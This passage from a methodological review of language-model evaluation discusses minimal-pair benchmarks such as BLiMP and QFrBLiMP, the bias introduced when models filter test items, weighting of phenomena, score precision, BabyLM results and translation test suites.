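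The claim that no model does better than one human judge therefore rests on point estimates. The evidence against the forced-choice models is firmer. When the target is every pair with support under 75% (50 pairs in BLiMP and 255 in the French set), all of these models do clearly worse than three people on both sets.

### Filtering makes a test easier

A validator's mistakes would do less harm if they were random. To see whether they are, Tang and Qu tested ten open language models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on both sets by the usual comparison of whole-sentence probabilities. They used Gemini's ratings as the main filter, since it had the highest F1 on BLiMP. Then they looked only at pairs that most people supported and calculated

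Δ = accuracy on flagged pairs − accuracy on the other pairs.

If the filter's false alarms were random, Δ would be about zero. It was −18.9 points, with a 95% interval from −22.1 to −15.8. With the other six validators, the gap ranged from 18.2 to 32.1 points, and it went in the same direction for all 70 pairs of tested model and validator.

Some of this is expected, since pairs that puzzle one judge may be hard for everyone. Pairs flagged by a single person were 13.7 points harder for the models. The pairs flagged by each of the seven validators were harder still, so the validators' errors match those of the tested models more closely than one person's disagreements do. Tang and Qu suggest that both kinds of model learn from similar text and so prefer the same sentences, but their data don't establish the cause.

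Deleting the flagged pairs removes many items that people get right and models get wrong. It raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of random pairs did. On the French set, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 87.6% on all the pairs, 90.1% after removing pairs that people didn't support, and 93.3% after removing pairs that Gemini flagged. At most two of the 45 possible pairs of models traded places in the ranking. A filtered set can therefore still show which model is better, but it makes all the models look closer to human performance than they are.

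The 18.9-point figure comes mostly from Quebec French, which supplied 341 of the 364 flagged pairs whose labels people supported. In one of them, the preferred word is *copinages*, not the English loanword *plugs*. Eleven of the 12 judges chose the sentence with *copinages*, but only two of the ten tested models gave it the higher probability. The judges had to choose the sentence that was *bien écrite* ("well written"), which encourages people to apply the standard they learned at school. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between the official standard and everyday usage.

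Results on the other two sets suggest the effect is not limited to French. On BLiMP alone, the gap was 15.7 points, but the interval is wide (2.7 to 28.9) because only 23 pairs were flagged. Tang and Qu then repeated the test on the 756 rated pairs of BLiMP-NL, with every prompt, filter and criterion fixed beforehand. Because each person had rated only one sentence of a pair, they redefined support as the chance that a randomly chosen rating of the good sentence is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the bad one. The flagged pairs were 13.4 points harder, and filtering raised scores by 1.6 points more than removing pairs at random.

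The Dutch results are weaker in one respect, because only one of the seven validators flagged pairs that were reliably harder than those flagged by a single person. On both BLiMP and the Dutch set, the average score was the same whether Gemini or people did the filtering. So there is good evidence that model-flagged pairs are hard for models, but only the French set shows that filtering by a model inflates scores more than filtering by people.

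Sets that a model has already screened warrant caution. Oba and Sugawara, for example, kept only the CxMP items that a language model had approved, so their later check by native speakers couldn't recover any sound items that the model had rejected.

Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them. On the French set, people would read 426 pairs instead of 1,693, and they could keep the 341 that speakers support. They would still miss 27 of the 112 unsupported pairs, because Gemini didn't flag those.

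## Comparing models by phenomenon

Scoring models on a labelled test set gives a table with a row for each model and a column for each phenomenon. For the GLUE diagnostic set, Wang and colleagues recommend comparing different models' scores on the same category. They advise against comparing one model's scores across categories to find its weak spots.

### Difficulty differs between phenomena

The best GLUE baseline of 2018 scored 35 on predicate-argument structure and 14 on knowledge (R3 × 100). The knowledge items may be harder, and the two groups have different mixes of answers, so the gap doesn't show that the model understands sentence structure better than facts. Comparing models on the knowledge items alone is safer. A simpler model, trained on all nine GLUE tasks at once, scored 27 on those items, although its overall diagnostic score was 18 against the best model's 28.

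BLiMP's scores show how much a model's apparent weaknesses depend on the comparison. The table shows GPT-2's accuracy on four phenomena minus each of three reference scores: the accuracy of individual crowd workers, the average accuracy of the four models in the original paper, and the accuracy of the 5-gram model.

| Phenomenon | GPT-2 | Minus people | Minus average model | Minus 5-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
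| Irregular forms | 84.1 | −12.9 | +1.4 | +4.6 |
| Control and raising | 80.5 | −3.4 | +8.6 | +12.0 |
| NPI licensing | 78.9 | −9.2 | +21.1 | +33.4 |
| Islands | 70.6 | −14.3 | +14.9 | +13.4 |

Irregular forms have the highest raw accuracy of the four phenomena. But people hardly ever get them wrong, the LSTM (89.1%) scored higher than GPT-2 on them, and a model that uses only the previous four words gets 79.5%. Islands have the lowest raw accuracy, but GPT-2 scores well above the other models on them.

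*BLiMPPI* (2026) tested 14 language models on a multilingual set of minimal pairs for polarity items such as *any*. The best predictor of a model's scores was how well n-gram models could solve the items, regardless of the language or the model's size or training. The paper recommends n-gram baselines as standard practice for linguistic benchmarks, but these baselines don't explain why a model fails. To explain failures, the paper uses linguistic factors such as the distance between a polarity item and the word that permits it, which become informative once the conditions are balanced.

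Hu and colleagues used the method in the third column for their 34 suites. For model m and suite s, with accuracy a(m, s), they calculated

d(m, s) = a(m, s) − (average of a over all models on suite s),

and then averaged these differences by type of model or amount of training text. Subtracting the average removes the difficulty of the suite, so a model gets no credit for an easy one.

However, the differences depend on which models are compared, and adding a strong model lowers the values for all the others. They also don't reveal failures that all the models share. On binding in the Chinese set CLiMP, where all 11 models were at chance, the differences would be close to zero, as they would be if every model had scored 98%. Hu and colleagues sensibly published the absolute scores as well.

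### Weighting the phenomena

BLiMP's overall score is the share of all 67,000 pairs that a model gets right. Each of the 67 paradigms therefore counts equally, and determiner-noun agreement, with eight paradigms, counts four times as much as ellipsis, with two. One could just as well give each of the 12 phenomena the same weight:

| | Average over 67 paradigms | Average over 12 phenomena |
|---|---|---|
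| Crowd workers | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| GPT-2 | 81.5 | 82.8 |
| LSTM | 69.8 | 72.0 |
| Transformer-XL | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| 5-gram | 61.2 | 59.7 |

The change comes mostly from anaphor agreement, ellipsis and irregular forms, the three phenomena with two paradigms each. Together they make up 9% of the first average and 25% of the second. The LSTM's average rises because it scored about 90% on two of them, and the 5-gram model's average falls because it scored 47.9% on anaphor agreement and 36.9% on ellipsis.

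GPT-2's lead over the LSTM shrinks from 11.7 points to 10.8, but no reasonable weighting would reverse it. GPT-2 is ahead on 11 of the 12 phenomena, and the LSTM would lead overall only if irregular forms made up about 70% of the total. The order of the LSTM and Transformer-XL is much less secure. Transformer-XL is ahead on seven phenomena but slightly behind overall. Leaving out irregular forms and weighting the other 11 phenomena equally puts Transformer-XL ahead, 71.4% to 70.5%.

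If one model leads on every phenomenon, it ranks first however the phenomena are weighted. If different models lead on different phenomena and their overall scores are close, the ranking mostly reflects how many paradigms the builders happened to write for each phenomenon.

### How precise is a score?

Suppose a model would get a share p of all possible items of some type right, and a test contains n of them, drawn independently. The usual 95% margin of error is

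1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

At 80% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.5 points for 1,000 items, ±7.8 for 100 and ±17.5 for 20. Most of the suites that Hu and colleagues used have 20 to 30 items, and a score of 80% on a 20-item suite could reflect a true accuracy from the low 60s to the high 90s.

Warstadt and colleagues assume that 1,000 pairs per paradigm are enough to limit random noise. The formula supports them only if the pairs are independent, and pairs from one template aren't. They share a structure and reuse the same words, so a model that is wrong about a verb will tend to be wrong on every pair that contains it. A standard correction from survey statistics is

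effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of pairs in each group that shares a word and r is the correlation between a model's results within a group. If 1,000 pairs use 100 verbs ten times each and r is 0.3, they are worth about 270 independent pairs, and the margin at 80% grows from ±2.5 to ±4.8. Even this covers only new pairs from the same template. A second linguist writing a different template for the same phenomenon could get a very different score, as GPT-2's results on two sets of islands (70.6% and 95.1%) suggest.

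Comparing two models is easier than measuring one, because both take the same items and only the items on which they differ matter. For example, model A might get 80 of 100 items right and model B 88. If B alone is right on ten items and A alone on two, the difference is probably real, because two equally good models would split 12 items at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time. If B alone is right on 18 and A alone on ten, the scores are still 88 and 80, but equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. Published tables rarely report how many items only one of the models got right.

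Comparing models on many phenomena also makes false positives more likely. If two models are equally good on 12 phenomena and a researcher tests each difference at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is about 46%. With BLiMP's 67 paradigms, the researcher should expect about three such differences.

Scores also vary between training runs. When Warstadt and Bowman trained GPT and BERT on CoLA 20 times each, the standard deviation of the MCC was 0.023 for GPT and 0.032 for BERT. GPT's best run (0.575) nearly matched BERT's average (0.582), so a researcher who published one lucky run of GPT could easily have concluded that the two models were equal. Scoring details matter too. Warstadt and colleagues report 81.5% for GPT-2 in their main results but about 84% in an experiment with four sizes of the same model, and don't explain the difference.

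Popa and colleagues deal with several of these problems at once in their Romanian study. They drew 10,000 random samples of the pairs within each phenomenon, and each time also drew at random from the five training runs of each model. To compare two conditions, they used the same draw of pairs for both and matched runs that had the same random seed. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. GPT-2 scored 2.1 points higher when trained on captions of videos for children aged 0 to 4 instead of 5 to 8 (interval 0.9 to 3.2). GPT-BERT scored only 0.2 points higher (−1.0 to 1.4), so its difference may well be zero. The method still treats the 50 phenomena and the linguists' choice of items as fixed.

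### Data or type of model?

Two of the best-known comparisons seem to contradict each other. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that the amount of training data mattered most for BLiMP scores, while Hu and colleagues found that the type of model mattered more than the amount of data for scores on their own test set. The two papers tested some of the same models, including GPT-2, Transformer-XL and an LSTM that Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. GPT-2 scored higher than the other two on both test sets, so the disagreement is about why it did better.

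Warstadt and colleagues suggest that the differences in score may come more from the amount of training text than from architecture. The LSTM and Transformer-XL have different architectures but were trained on similar amounts of Wikipedia text, and they scored almost the same. GPT-2 was trained on roughly 80 times as much text and scored about 12 points higher. But it was also trained on a different kind of text, and Warstadt and colleagues call their explanation speculative.

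Hu and colleagues had the better design for this question, since they trained every type of model on the same four samples of text. But the types differed in more than architecture, because the RNNG also had parse trees and GPT-2 used a borrowed set of word pieces. They found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis without GPT-2 and without the 5-gram model, which leaves the RNNG as the most likely source of much of the effect. They report that one model with trees matched a plain sequence model trained on about 100 times as much text. That is impressive, but it partly reflects the extra information in the trees.

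The two studies' results agree quite well where their experiments were similar. In both, more training text helped most on agreement. For the LSTM that Warstadt and colleagues retrained, each doubling of the training text added 4.3 points on determiner-noun agreement but only 0.8 on NPIs. The claim that data matters most depends on results from GPT-2, which was trained on far more text than any model in either controlled experiment.

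Whether data or architecture matters more depends on how much each varies among the models compared. Data would matter most in a study of four similar networks trained on anything from a million to a trillion words, while architecture would matter most in a study of very different networks trained on 10 to 20 million words. It makes more sense to measure the effect of a particular change at a particular scale. On Popa and colleagues' handwritten Romanian items, ten times as much text added 7 to 8 points, and replacing GPT-2 with GPT-BERT added 4 to 7. In English, Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 got 75% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, while ELC-BERT, a network that sees the words on both sides of a gap, got 80% after only 10 million. In models with billions of parameters trained on far more text, the advantage of built-in syntax largely disappears.

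### Is argument structure easy?

Warstadt and Bowman concluded from annotated CoLA that models have a strong command of unusual argument structures, such as passives and *Sue gave Dan a book*. A year later, the BLiMP paper, also led by Warstadt, listed argument structure among the models' weak areas. The earlier models' training on CoLA sentences probably explains part of the difference, as the BLiMP paper says, but there are at least two other reasons.

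The CoLA result is hard to interpret as a comparison. Of the 1,043 sentences, 428 have the feature "argument types" and 421 have "argument alternations". A model's score on a feature present in about 40% of a set will tend to be close to its overall score, and that closeness was the evidence that argument structure is easy.

The labels also mean different things. A CoLA label only marks that a construction is present, while in BLiMP's argument-structure pairs the error itself is in how the verb is used, as in *Rose wasn't boasting Mark*. CoLA's label mostly tests whether a model can handle sentences with a certain structure, and BLiMP's mostly tests whether it has learned how particular verbs can be used. BLiMP's test is harder, since speakers often stretch verbs to new uses, which makes such errors harder to spot.

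Results from Romanian suggest that a phenomenon's difficulty also depends on the model. On the argument-structure pairs in BLiMP-RO, people chose the intended sentence 97.6% of the time. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words of captions got 68.0% right, which was below its average. RoBERT, a Romanian model trained on much more text, got 98.4%, which was above its average. GPT-2's training text may not have included the verbs often enough.

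### BabyLM

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train models on little text, began in 2023 and is the most regular use of BLiMP for comparing models. Its main track allows 100 million words of training text and a smaller track allows 10 million. The organisers test all entries in the same way. The standard 100-million-word English collection consists of transcribed speech to children (29 million words), children's stories (26 million), film subtitles (20 million), Simple English Wikipedia (15 million) and transcribed conversations (9 million).

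*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes several measures that make the comparison fairer. The organisers use the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, as a baseline. They keep some tests secret until two weeks before the deadline so that teams can't tune their models to them. Since 2025 they have also limited the total number of words a model may read in training, counting repeats, to 100 million in the small track and a billion in the others. They did this because models in 2024 had improved with more passes over the data, which favoured teams with more computers, and because a child doesn't hear the same sentence dozens of times.

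Besides BLiMP, the tests cover general language understanding, knowledge of the world and, since 2025, how well a model's surprisals match human reading times. One test compares models' and people's preferences for the past tense of invented verbs, such as *ved*, *veeded* or *vode* for *veed*.

The most popular approach in 2025 was again curriculum learning, which presents the training text in a planned order, such as from simple to complex. But the most effective entries changed the network or the training objective. The winners included a diffusion model, which fills in a text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right.

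Bazin and colleagues found that increasing the training data from 10 million words to 100 million mostly doesn't help on the phenomena where a model is weak after the first 10 million. Ranking contest entries by average score can easily hide this pattern across phenomena. The researchers also found no consistent benefit from training on speech to children rather than on Wikipedia.

Scores from different years aren't directly comparable because the rules change. The best BLiMP score that Bazin and colleagues list is GPT-BERT's 86%, from 2024. That year, there was no limit on how many times a model could be trained on the same text, and the winning team had added educational web pages and synthetic textbooks to the standard text.

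*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced a new multilingual track for the 2026 round, with a corpus modelled on what children hear and read. According to the BabyLM website, the evaluation focuses on English, Dutch and Chinese. On 6 May 2026, the best scores on the leaderboard were 80.75% on BLiMP (English), 81.70% on BLiMP-NL (Dutch) and 78.60% on ZhoBLiMP (Chinese).

*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) compares these figures with the 85.97% that its own model, a GPT-2 trained only on French, got on the Quebec French set QFrBLiMP, and notes that the French score is higher than all three. The paper adds that each set is a separate instrument, which weakens the comparison considerably. The four sets cover different phenomena and check answers in different ways, so a gap of 4 or 7 points between languages is very weak evidence of which model has learned its language better. The comparison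 breaks GLUE's rule on a larger scale. Testing a second model on QFrBLiMP would be much more informative.

### Test suites for translation

Translation also has labelled test sets. In 2017 Pierre Isabelle, Colin Cherry and George Foster wrote 108 short English sentences that are hard to translate into French because the two languages use different structures or word forms. Each sentence comes with a yes-or-no question for a bilingual judge. For *The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us*, the question is whether the French verb agrees with its subject. The subject is the plural *calls*, but the singular *mother* is next to the verb.

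The judge ignores everything else about the translation, so a clumsy sentence with the right verb passes. Judging this way is faster and more consistent than grading overall quality. It also gives each item one phenomenon label, as TSNLP's builders wanted for their parsers.

Isabelle and colleagues used the sentences to compare older systems, which translate phrase by phrase, with the neural networks that were then replacing them. A neural system trained on the same data as two older ones got about half of the sentences right, while the older ones got about a third. Yet the neural system and the better of the older ones had almost the same BLEU score, the usual automatic measure, which counts words and phrases shared with a human translation. The results by phenomenon showed that the neural system was better mainly at agreement and other matters of word form. With 108 sentences, only large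 differences like these are reliable.

WMT, the main yearly conference on machine translation, opened its competition to test suites of this kind in 2018. Anyone can contribute source sentences, the competing systems translate them along with the ordinary test data, and the contributors analyse the output. One of the first suites came from DFKI, which had been a partner in TSNLP. The suite had about 5,000 German sentences covering 106 phenomena in 14 categories, with an emphasis on verb tense and mood. DFKI used it to compare 16 systems translating into English.

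Judging 80,000 translations by hand would have been impractical, so the builders wrote search patterns that accept or reject each translation by checking only the relevant part. People decided the cases that the patterns didn't settle. The builders' tables follow the same principle as GLUE's rule. They compare the systems within each category and mark all those that are statistically tied for best, which avoids declaring a winner based on two or three sentences.

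WMT kept the test suites after large language models began to compete with specialised translation systems, and in 2024 it invited contributors to help "break" these models. Contributors bring new suites or new sentences each time, so a rise in accuracy from one year to the next may come from easier sentences as well as better systems. Comparisons within the same year are sound because all the systems translate the same sentences.

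### Do profiles predict anything?

Wang and colleagues did not expect scores on the GLUE diagnostic set to reflect performance in applications, because experts had chosen its items by hand and natural language inference has no natural distribution of inputs to sample from.

Across the 17 baselines in the GLUE paper, a model's score on the diagnostic set has a correlation of about 0.65 with its average on the nine main tasks, which falls to about 0.34 without the two weakest models. The model with the best average, 70.0, scored 22 on the diagnostic set, while a model with an average of 66.5 scored 28. The diagnostic score has a higher correlation, about 0.87, with accuracy on MNLI, the large inference task used to train the models for the diagnostic set. It therefore predicts results on the same task with different sentences better than it predicts results on other tasks.

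Álvarez-Mellado and Gonzalo (2026), in *Towards a Diagnostic and Predictive Evaluation Methodology for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, make a much stronger claim for hand-made sets. Their task is to find anglicisms (words borrowed from English) in Spanish text. Whether a program finds one depends on features such as its length, its position in the sentence and whether its spelling looks Spanish (*online* does, *streaming* doesn't). Some words are ambiguous, like *pie*, which is an anglicism in a lemon-pie recipe and otherwise means "foot".

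Real text contains few anglicisms, and most of them look alike, so a linguist wrote sentences for each combination of features. A program then varied the capital letters and quotation marks in every possible way, because earlier programs had relied on them as clues. The resulting set, BLAS, has 1,836 sentences, but these are 12 versions each of only 153 originals, so the effective sample is smaller.

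Álvarez-Mellado and Gonzalo tested six models on BLAS and compared the results with COALAS, an older set of real text. The scores are recall, the percentage of anglicisms that a model finds:

| Model | BLAS | COALAS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 36.4 | 32.1 |
| mBERT | 23.8 | 76.2 |
| BiLSTM-CRF (codeswitch) | 23.8 | 78.7 |
| BETO | 23.6 | 75.5 |
| BiLSTM-CRF (unadapted) | 23.6 | 78.3 |
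| CRF | 6.5 | 43.0 |

All the models except Llama were trained on COALAS, and they found far fewer anglicisms in the new BLAS sentences. Llama was given only a few examples in its prompt, and its score hardly changed between the two sets, so it ranked last on COALAS but first on BLAS. The four models in the middle are too close together on BLAS to rank.

According to the abstract, scores on BLAS predict performance on external datasets with a median correlation of 0.85. In the table, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.05 across the six models. Without Llama it is above 0.99, almost entirely because the CRF, the oldest type of model, is far behind on both sets. This doesn't contradict the 0.85, because COALAS is not external data for the models that trained on it, but it shows how much a single model can change a correlation based on so few. If each of the reported correlations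 covers these six models, one of 0.85 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98.

The result is still plausible because BLAS tests the task its users care about, on a wider range of cases than they would find in a random sample of text. The GLUE scores predicted accuracy on MNLI for the same reason. Sets like BLiMP and the syntactic suites are further from most applications. Among the billion-parameter models trained with and without labelled brackets, the one with the best grammar scores was not the best at knowledge and reasoning, so someone using those scores to choose a model for answering questions would have picked the wrong one.
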